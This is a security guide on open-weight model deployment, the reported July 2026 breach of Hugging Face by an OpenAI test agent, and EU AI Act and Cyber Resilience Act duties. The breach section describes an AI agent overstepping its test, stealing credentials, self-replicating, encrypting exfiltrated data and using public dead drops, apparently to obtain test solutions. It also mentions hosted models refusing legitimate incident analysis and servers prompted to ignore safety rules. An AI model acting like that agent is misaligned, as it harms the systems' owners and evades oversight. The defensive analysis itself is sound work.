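According to SentinelOne, when no provider sees all the traffic, no one is there to detect abuse, enforce terms of use or close accounts. If a criminal spreads 20,000 phishing messages evenly over 400 open servers, each server receives only 50 requests. A hosted provider might link the accounts and notice the campaign, but nobody combines the logs from the open servers, and many owners keep none. SentinelOne could not identify the network type of up to 19% of the servers, which makes it harder to find an owner to warn. At least 201 servers used standard system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

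The accountant's firm can rebuild the part of this monitoring that protects its own systems. The proxy can record which key sent each request, when, from which computer and how long the exchange was. The firm can use these records to set alerts for a key in use at three in the morning, an attempt to create a model or a sudden rise in traffic. It should store the records on another machine, where somebody who takes over the model server can't delete them. The firm won't learn from its own logs that an attacker has just tried the same method on 50 other firms, so it has to get such warnings from advisories or other deployers.

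In return, no outside company reads the firm's contracts. Help Net Security lists this among the main reasons people use Ollama, along with avoiding usage fees and limits. But a log of full conversations lets an employer read what employees ask, and it needs as much protection as the contracts. The firm might keep the basic records for a year and the full text for two weeks, with access only for the person who investigates incidents. A shorter period exposes less in a break-in but leaves an investigator less evidence.

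## The Hugging Face breach: isolation and incident response at a shared hub

The accountant's firm can secure its own server, but it can't inspect the security of the hub that supplies its models. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to obtain the test's solutions.

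The attack exploited familiar weaknesses. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face judged that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws, but not at that speed and scale.

### From an uploaded dataset to several clusters

Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. Programs called workers then open the files automatically so that visitors can preview and search them. A configuration file specifies where the data is and how the worker should read it.

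*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's description of two flaws in the program that reads these configurations. A file-reading flaw let a dataset present files on the worker's disk as part of its data, so the worker returned its source code and environment variables, which contained secrets and access tokens. A template flaw involving Jinja2, the language of most chat templates, let text in the configuration run as code.

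One control that worked at this stage was a list of approved web addresses, the only ones from which the worker could fetch data. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, explains that the agent first tried to make the worker request credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where machines get information about themselves and temporary keys. The list blocked those requests, but it didn't cover local files. Once the agent could run code inside the worker, it no longer had to make requests through the configuration and read credentials directly from the metadata service. noze reports that Hugging Face closed that path only after the incident.

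The agent then took less than three hours to gain control of several clusters (groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together). At 19:53 UTC on July 11, it started a container with access to the underlying machine's disk, which gave it full control of that machine. At 21:23 it used a key it had found to connect the machine to the company's private network. At 22:43 it used a stolen credential that made it an administrator of those clusters. The next day it reached internal devices and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face cut off its access on July 13.

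### Isolating the processing of uploads

A worker that opens strangers' datasets needs the same protection as a server that loads a stranger's model, because the danger is the same. Any dataset that could make the worker read a file could expose the secrets in its environment.

In a stricter design, the hub would start a new virtual machine for each dataset, copy in only that dataset and give the machine no network access. The worker would write its preview to a folder, and a separate program that never opens the dataset would publish it. The file-reading flaw would then have exposed only the worker's code and the attacker's own upload. The template flaw would still have let the attacker run code, but the machine would have held no credentials, and the hub would have erased it minutes later.

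This design takes more computing power and delays the preview, but it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Hugging Face has closed both paths the agent used, but this prevents only a repeat of this attack. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that data pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing.

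A deployer can't make a hub use isolation or confirm that it does, but the deployer can isolate its own systems in the same way. If the accountant's firm lets clients upload contracts, the program that opens those files should have no access to other clients' folders.

### Credentials that opened too much

The credential the agent used at 22:43 belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. A setup mistake had put the connector's account in Kubernetes' group of unrestricted administrators. A separate account for each cluster, with only the permissions the connector needed, would have limited what the agent could do with the credential.

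Narrow permissions worked better elsewhere. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. But the agent still read one stored object that contained 136 keys. A single allowed request can expose many keys if they are stored together, so it is safer to keep each key in a separate entry with its own permissions.

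SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, a common recommendation after such attacks. They limit the use of a stolen token because it soon expires. In this case, the agent also stole a signing key, the secret that the system uses to issue tokens, so it could keep making new valid ones. To stop this, the defender has to replace the signing key and reject every token signed with the old one.

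Kubernetes admission controls can check each request to start a container and refuse any that would give it dangerous permissions, whoever makes the request. A rule against containers that can reach the host's disk would have blocked the step at 19:53. Hugging Face said it had introduced stricter admission controls after the breach.

The company also rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Rebuilding is safer than removing the malicious programs a team has found, because an intruder with full control of a machine can hide others. The agent had put copies of itself on eleven machines, and the copies restarted when stopped. The order of the work also matters, because if a team replaces a password while the intruder can still read the password store, the intruder gets the new one too.

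The damage was limited partly by the agent's behavior rather than by the controls. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A criminal with the same access could have deleted data or demanded a ransom.

### Alerts over a weekend

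Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and it said that links between these alerts had revealed the intrusion. But in accounts by Tech Trenches and noze, the warning didn't reach a person in time. Tech Trenches reports that the system linked the signals but didn't alert the on-call team. According to noze, the alerts had too low a priority and nobody combined them while the attack was under way.

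July 11 and 12 fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

SANS, a security training organization, points out that each of the agent's early probes looked too minor to escalate. It recommends planting fake credentials, since no legitimate program has a reason to use one. If the worker's environment had contained a fake database password, a single attempt to log in with it would have justified alerting someone immediately. The accountant's firm can do this on its model server at almost no cost.

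Defenders can also look for signs that an attacker is automated. Elastic lists several from this case. For example, the agent repeated commands seconds after they had succeeded, and it followed skilled attacks with malformed commands. These signs help an investigator interpret an alert, but Elastic advises against blocking programs based on them alone.

### What Hugging Face said about public files

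The hub's users most urgently needed to know whether the agent had changed anything they download. Hugging Face answered on July 16, before it had finished investigating, and gave a fuller account on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which it corrected over the following days.

| Subject | July 16 | July 27 and later corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | The agent read five customer datasets; no others affected |
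| Container images and published packages | Clean, after a check | Files match their expected hashes; no unauthorized change to code or release |
| Customer and partner data | Assessment still under way | Five datasets, and records of searches on the dataset server |
| Internal systems | Some datasets, several credentials and several clusters | Also an internal database, source code and one object with 136 keys |
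| Way in | Two paths for running code | One path for reading files and one for running code |

The July 27 account reassured customers but showed that the agent had got further into the company than the first notice suggested. The agent had obtained permission to change source code and had opened a pull request (a proposed change) to test the system that builds the company's software. Hugging Face first said the five datasets contained solutions to the test, but later said only that their names and files suggested a connection.

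Dubach considers these revisions a sign of healthy reporting because the company dated its corrections. Forlini describes one of them, about the cloud company Modal, as a quiet edit. The agent had used a server that a Modal customer left open to the internet as a base, but Modal's own systems were not compromised. A user who read only the first version could have blamed the wrong company, so it is worth putting a dated list of changes at the top of any incident report.

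### No evidence and proof

The two July 16 statements about public files differ in strength. A matching hash is positive evidence that a container image is the one the company released, provided the intruder couldn't alter the recorded hash.

"No evidence of tampering" means that investigators looked for signs of a change and found none. Its value depends on where they looked and what they could read. Here, the agent had split up, encrypted and compressed much of what it sent. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encryption. If Hugging Face had stopped after the first search and replaced only those credentials, the other three quarters would have remained usable.

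noze says network records rule out bulk extraction from the internal database. Dubach is more careful, and limits the finding to the logs and machines that Hugging Face examined. His reading is the safer one. Some stolen material certainly left, because the agent used public Hugging Face datasets to pass files along. HiddenLayer found two of these repositories through its routine monitoring, catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files that were largely intact, as its account in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* explains. Anyone else who found the repositories could have copied the files too.

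The published findings are also mostly Hugging Face's own. It hired outside forensic specialists, but noze notes that there was no independent forensic report as of July 29. OpenAI later commissioned an assessment from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, which studied the models' behavior rather than Hugging Face's files. None of this is reason to think that someone altered public models. The agent was apparently after something else, and Hugging Face published an unusual amount of detail. But users without evidence of their own have to trust the company's review.

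A hub could reduce that dependence by keeping a list of every public file's hash outside its production systems, under separate passwords. If each of the 3.3 million public model repositories has 20 files, the list would take about 2.1 gigabytes at 32 bytes per hash. After a breach, the hub could compare the list with its current files and investigate every difference. If it also published the list each day, users could repeat the comparison.

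### What users could check for themselves

Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. An access token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. A thief can use a read-only token to download the owner's private models, or a token with write access to upload a new version of a model under the owner's name. A stolen Northfield token with write access could therefore put all of Northfield's customers at risk.

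After replacing a token, Northfield should check that the old one no longer works and look for uploads, new members and new tokens that nobody at the company recognizes. It also has to find and update every program that used the old token, or its releases will fail. The accountant's firm doesn't need a token to download most public models and can delete any token it doesn't use.

To check whether the files were changed, the firm needs hashes from before the attack. If it had recorded the hashes of Northfield's model in June, it could download the same revision on July 17 and compare the two sets. A match would show that the hub was still delivering the same files. Hashes first recorded on July 17 would show only whether the files had changed since then. A hash copied from the hub's page after a breach is no better, because an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the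 hash displayed beside it.

Pinning a revision protects less against a breach of the hub than against an impostor who takes over an account name, because the deployer still depends on the hub's servers to deliver the right files for that revision. The deployer should therefore compare the hashes itself or check the publisher's signature, if there is one.

An internal copy made before the attack is also safe, but a mirror that updates automatically every night would copy an altered file. The firm should therefore require someone to approve each update.

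Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) notes that the first disclosure didn't include indicators of compromise, the addresses and file hashes that users could search for in their own networks to detect the attacker. The detailed timeline was more useful. Elastic used it to match each stage of the attack with detection rules that its customers could switch on, although Elastic sells those rules and has an interest in showing that they fit.

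### Investigating with a model that doesn't refuse

According to noze and Forlini, the hosted models that refused to do much of Hugging Face's log analysis were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The responders used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines to decode the agent's hidden messages and finish in hours an analysis that Hugging Face said would usually take days.

The refusals may have been avoidable. SC Media points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both give approved security teams access to more capable cyber models, through Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing respectively. A responder who had joined one of these programs beforehand might have been able to submit the same logs without a refusal.

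That is a reasonable criticism of any team that hadn't looked into these programs, but it doesn't remove the need for a local model. The team has to get approval before the emergency, and the provider can still change what it allows. SANS says an exception process is no substitute for a tested fallback model. Even with approval, the team would be sending stolen passwords and details of its own weaknesses to another company. In this incident, one possible provider was OpenAI, whose models turned out to be responsible.

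SANS warns that a local model analyzing the logs can easily report an attack that never happened, because the 17,000 or so recorded events included the agent's long passages of reasoning and test code that looked like malware. The logs may also contain prompt injections, so the model should have no passwords and no tools that can change anything. A person should check its important conclusions against the original logs.

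Responders should download and test the model well before they need it, and keep a copy outside the systems they might have to investigate. Hugging Face was investigating a breach of the hub that distributes GLM-5.2. A smaller company that lacks the hardware for such a large model can arrange in advance for an incident response firm to run one.

### Dependence on one hub

Hugging Face stores and scans model files, shows warnings about them, verifies organizations and records which models were derived from which. An intruder who controlled all these functions could alter both a file and much of the evidence that users rely on to judge it. There is no sign that this happened in July, but the agent did reach several of the company's clusters through one stolen credential.

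Hosting models on several hubs would make it easier to keep working when one hub fails. Northfield could publish the same signed files on two hubs, so customers could compare the copies or switch hubs. But Northfield would then have two accounts to protect, and the other large hubs do less scanning than Hugging Face. The accountant's firm needs only one model, so an internal copy would provide most of the same benefit for the price of a disk.

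In September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the hub open, The Next Web reported. NVIDIA makes the processors that many deployers use, develops serving software and publishes models. It has the money to improve the hub's security, and it already signs models in its own catalog, so it could encourage other publishers to sign theirs.

The purchase will also give NVIDIA influence over more of the stages between developer and deployer. A publisher that competes with NVIDIA may worry about relying on it for hosting, scanning and warnings. NVIDIA's promise to keep the hub open doesn't cover how the hub will handle a security report about one of NVIDIA's own models. Signatures and hashes that users can check outside the hub would be useful whether or not NVIDIA keeps its promise.

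### A joint incident plan

At least five organizations were connected to the July attack or its evidence. OpenAI ran the test, JFrog made the software the agent escaped through, Modal hosted the open server that one of its customers had set up, and Hugging Face was the target. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from logs it recovered from the open server.

These parties communicated poorly at first. Forlini reports that the attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI's employees did not begin to see signs of the escape until the weekend of July 18. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face already had. If the companies had shared what they knew sooner, Hugging Face might have known who the attacker was when it published its first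 disclosure.

Dubach recommends that organizations have a tested way to contact an affected third party and keep logs that others can use to reconstruct events. The table applies these ideas to a hub, a publisher (Northfield) and a deployer (the accountant's firm).

| Stage | Hub | Publisher | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | Stores file hashes outside its production systems | Registers a security contact and publishes its hashes elsewhere | Keeps approved copies, their hashes and a list of its tokens |
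| First day | Warns users, states what it doesn't know and suspends exposed tokens | Stops releases, replaces its tokens and checks recent uploads | Stops new downloads and keeps using its approved copy |
| Investigation | Shares indicators and the time range to search | Compares the hub's files with its originals | Searches its own logs and compares hashes |
| Recovery | Confirms which files it checked and dates each correction | Confirms its genuine releases, or publishes new ones | Resumes downloads after checking them |

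The plan needs to assign someone the authority for each step. Suspending every exposed token may interrupt thousands of publishers' automated releases, so a hub has to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies it. Northfield needs an employee who can confirm on a Sunday that a release is genuine. All parties should record times in UTC, or they will waste hours working out whether two log entries describe the same event.

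Warnings should also go out by more than one route. An intruder may control the hub's messaging system, so users need another place to check, such as a status page on separate servers. The accountant's firm is too small to negotiate a plan with Hugging Face, but its contract with Northfield can require Northfield to warn a named person within a day of any breach that might affect the model, and to confirm the warning by phone.

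## EU law and responsibility frameworks: who must do what

A contract can require Northfield to warn the accountant's firm about a flaw. Since September 2026, EU law has also required many software makers to give such warnings, even if their customers didn't ask for them. Suppose Northfield is based in the EU and sells its contract-reading model, a fine-tune of an open-weight general model, as part of a program that runs on customers' own computers. Some months later, it finds a security flaw in the program.

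Two EU laws apply. The AI Act regulates AI models and the systems people build from them, and the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of hardware and software products. A company can have duties under one but not the other.

### What the AI Act asks of open models

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and releases it in the EU. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives two criteria for such a model: it was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement of the Act began a year later.

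A provider normally has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 of the Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties. Northfield therefore has no right to the information that would most help it judge the general model's security.

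PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a downloadable model qualifies for the exemption only if its license lets people use, change and share it without commercial restrictions. A developer also loses the exemption by making money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as making money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. A publisher could therefore ask for email addresses to warn users about security flaws, but not use the same list for marketing.

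The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack, even if the weights are open. The Act's rules for general-purpose models contain no comparable security duty for providers of models without systemic risk.

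### One third of the original compute

Fine-tuning can also make Northfield a provider, but only on a very large scale. As of April 2026, the European Commission's *General FAQ* still set the threshold at more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) allow a company to estimate compute from the hardware it used or from the model's architecture. A common formula for the second method is *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the compute, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Suppose the general model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

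- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Northfield's fine-tuning on 300 million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 300 million = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Northfield has used about one 17,000th of the threshold. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than any collection of contracts contains.

Developers don't always disclose how much compute they used. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* says that a company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute should use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these fallback thresholds as the ordinary ones. Under that reading, the limit for this model would be about a seventh as high, but Northfield's compute would still be less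 than 1/2,000 of it.

A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

The threshold is meant to identify changes that affect a model's general abilities, and it is a poor guide to whether a change affects security. Paxton-Fear needed only ten training examples to make a model write vulnerable code, and quantizing a model involves no training. Neither change would make the person who made it a provider of the changed model.

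Northfield is still the provider of the AI system it sells, and its duties depend on what the system is for. Reading payment terms is a low-risk use. If the system ranked job applicants, it would be high-risk and face much stricter requirements. The EU postponed those requirements in 2026, and the Open Source Initiative now lists their start dates as December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

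### When a model counts as a product

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that customers install, but generally not software they only use through a website. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the Commission's final guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, gives a phone app and a web application as examples of the two. Northfield is a manufacturer under the Act because it sells an installed program under its own name. A competitor that offers only a hosted service generally would not be, though a separate EU directive sets security rules for medium-sized and larger cloud companies.

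It is less clear whether weights published alone are a product. The European Union defines software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that this generally means machine code, which a processor runs directly, or source code in a programming language. The weights in a safetensors file are neither, so on a literal reading, someone who publishes only weights has not published software.

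That reading is open to reasonable objections. Many model artifacts include Python files or a chat template, which are code, and weights determine what a program does as much as its code does. Neither the definition nor the draft's explanation of it mentions weights. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

The answer matters most to a company that gives weights away to attract customers. The Act covers only commercial supply, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the final guidance, explains that free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. The answer makes little difference to Northfield, whose weights are part of a program, or to a volunteer who earns nothing and so falls outside the Act.

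### Reporting a flaw that attackers are using

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this requirement also covers products put on the market before the Act's main duties begin.

Northfield has to report a vulnerability only if it is being actively exploited, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. If one of Northfield's own testers finds a flaw and nothing suggests an attack, reporting it to the authorities is voluntary.

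Suppose instead that a customer's logs show a criminal using the flaw to steal contracts. Northfield confirms this at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, January 12, 2027, and releases a fix on January 26.

| Deadline | Report | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 4 p.m. (24 hours) | Early warning | The exploited flaw, and the EU countries where Northfield knows the program is available |
| January 15, 4 p.m. (72 hours) | Fuller notification | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what Northfield and its users can do |
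| February 9 (14 days after the fix) | Final report | Severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

Northfield files the reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to the national incident response team. Northfield must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it is slow, the national team can tell them directly.

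The 24 hours start when Northfield becomes aware of the exploitation. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide, the Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited flaws, so Northfield should write down the time and its evidence. The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

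A severe incident can be reportable even if the program has no flaw. If somebody stole Northfield's release password and could use it to put malicious code into the program, Northfield would have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, then a month to submit the final report.

These reporting rules work best for attacks that leave evidence. Attackers could exploit a flaw like Ollama's memory leak unnoticed for months before anyone has the proof that makes reporting mandatory.

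### Fixing flaws from December 2027

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin on December 11, 2027. Before selling a product, a manufacturer will have to assess its security risks, design it to address them and document the result. The manufacturer will also have to check components from other parties, including free ones. The European Union suggests looking at a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. Tests are the most useful option for model weights because few model flaws are listed in any database.

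If the flaw is in a component, Northfield must report it to whoever maintains that component, fix its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix. This works for serving software, whose maintainers can adopt the fix. But the developer of the general model may have no practical way to repair the weights, or may have stopped working on them. Northfield would still have to protect its customers by retraining the model, replacing it or removing the affected feature. Orrick explains that using a free component doesn't make Northfield responsible for that component's compliance, but the finished product must comply as a whole.

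The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Five years is a long time for a language model, so Northfield should plan to replace the model at least once. A replacement may count as a "substantial modification", and Northfield would then have to assess the product again. This is likely if the new model gives the program a new purpose or increases its security risk. An update that only fixes a flaw doesn't count.

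Different versions of a program may also count as separate products. According to Orrick, this applies to variants with different components, settings or functions, which might include a 4-bit and an 8-bit edition. Northfield could use one risk assessment for both only if the difference doesn't affect security. Some harmful behavior appears only after quantization, so Northfield would have to test both editions before claiming that the difference doesn't matter for security.

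Whether the new duties apply also depends on when a version first went on sale. The Commission treats all downloads of an unchanged program as on the market from the first day anyone could get it. Most of the duties would therefore not apply to a version that Northfield released in January 2027 and never substantially changed, even if someone bought it in 2028. The accountant's firm should ask which version it is getting and when support ends.

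Under these duties, Northfield must tell its users about flaws and provide updates. This does more to protect existing copies than anything an open model's developer normally offers, but the updates don't reach converted copies or users who decline them.

### Stewards, hubs and volunteers

Northfield gets much of what it sells from people who don't sell anything. The Cyber Resilience Act has a lighter set of rules for open-source stewards, organizations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a free serving program could be a steward. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a documented security policy that promotes secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking the Act's rules.

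The Act doesn't cover individuals who offer free software without making money from it, or programmers who contribute code to a project but don't control its releases. Hosting other people's software doesn't by itself make a hub a distributor, but supplying that software as part of its own business can.

A volunteer who quantizes Northfield's model and uploads it for free therefore has no duties under either law. A company that repackages models to attract users to its own paid software might have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the files count as software.

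If the accountant's firm runs a volunteer's conversion with free software, there may be no manufacturer, and so nobody with a legal duty to send the firm a fix. The firm would have a manufacturer to turn to if it bought Northfield's program instead.

### Three voluntary ways to divide the work

Voluntary frameworks don't depend on a sale, so they can cover people whom the law leaves out. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. It divides 15 measures among model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. Northfield is both an adapter and an application developer.

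NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-218A in 2024 as an AI supplement to its guidance on secure software development. It names three roles: producers of AI models, producers of AI systems and acquirers, who buy or use those systems.

| Party | EU AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Partnership on AI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Provider, with fewer duties if the model is open source | Usually none if it earns nothing from the model | Filter data, test, document and mark the model | Model producer |
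| Northfield | Provider of the system, but not of the model | Manufacturer | Add safeguards for its own use, monitor misuse, accept reports | Model producer and system producer |
| Hub | Not a provider through hosting alone | Not a distributor through hosting alone | Moderate models, enforce rules, accept reports | No role of its own |
| Volunteer who quantizes | None | None if unpaid | No measure assigned | No role of its own |
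| Accountant's firm | Deployer | User | None, unless it builds its own application | Acquirer |

The Partnership on AI's framework is the most specific of these about who does which tasks, but its division of tasks doesn't always fit the attacks in the earlier cases. It makes the original developer mainly responsible for safety tests and gives adapters a supporting part. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals or add a backdoor, Northfield's tests of the finished model are at least as important as the developer's. Under the framework, developers should also release models with "digital signatures", but its examples are watermarks and hidden identifiers for tracing misuse. Unlike model signing, these wouldn't let the accountant's firm check that its files are unchanged.

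Responsibility frameworks barely cover volunteers who convert models. The Partnership on AI lists "optimizers" among the people who need good documentation, but assigns them no tasks. NIST's category of model producers could include converters if read broadly, but NIST sets no separate tasks for someone who only changes a model's precision. Yet a converter can replace the chat template, break the link to the original signature and make it uncertain whether earlier test results still apply.

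The framework from CoSAI, an industry coalition, divides responsibility by technical layer. It has a separate layer for serving, so it fits a flaw like Ollama's memory leak better than the Partnership on AI's four roles, which leave out developers of serving software. CoSAI's framework has no separate role for converters either.

NIST suggests that an acquirer and its suppliers agree on who will carry out each practice and how they will show they have done it. The accountant's firm could write this agreement into its contract with Northfield.

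### Licenses without warranties

An open license is also an agreement, but it gives the user very few assurances. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license. Both licenses provide the material "as is", without a warranty, and exclude the publisher's liability as far as the law allows. If the general model has a flaw, Northfield usually can't claim its losses from the developer.

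Those terms don't reduce what Northfield owes its own customers. It can't defend itself to the authorities by saying the faulty component was free and came without a warranty. The Apache license even allows a company to sell its own warranty for the software, if it does so on its own responsibility.

EU law on defective products makes a manufacturer liable for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault, and a lack of security updates can count as a defect. But only individuals can claim under it, so the accountant's firm would have to rely mainly on its contract if it lost a client because of a leaked document.

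Besides the test results and warnings discussed earlier, that contract should therefore state when support ends, how quickly Northfield will fix a serious flaw, and what Northfield will do if the general model's developer stops supporting the model. It should also specify what compensation Northfield will pay, since a promise to fix a flaw doesn't cover losses that have already occurred.

### Unpaid maintainers and overloaded deployers

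Open-source groups objected strongly to early versions of the Cyber Resilience Act. ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* called the lawmakers' later agreement a reprieve for developers. The objection is understandable, because a volunteer who spends an evening quantizing a model gains nothing from it and has no legal department. If every upload brought a 24-hour reporting duty and a duty to provide updates for five years, many volunteers would stop sharing. Small firms would lose models that fit their hardware, and fewer outsiders would examine and repair what large developers release.

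Somebody still has to do the checking, and deployers are often badly placed to do it. A firm of 20 accountants doesn't employ anyone who can compare two chat templates. Deployers also end up repeating each other's work. If 1,000 firms each spend five hours finding out how the same file was made, they spend 5,000 hours on facts that whoever converted the file could have written down in ten minutes at the time.

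The two arguments concern different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. Years of support are expensive, and it is fair to expect them only from someone who is paid. Recording the original model's hashes, the conversion tool and its settings takes almost no effort. A hub could require this information with every upload without making volunteers liable for flaws.

The Cyber Resilience Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for free software. Companies that depend on a component could pay for its attestation. Northfield and its competitors could share the cost of having one serving program assessed, instead of each testing it alone or expecting its maintainers to pay. Whether they could do the same for the general model depends on whether weights are software, which is unsettled.
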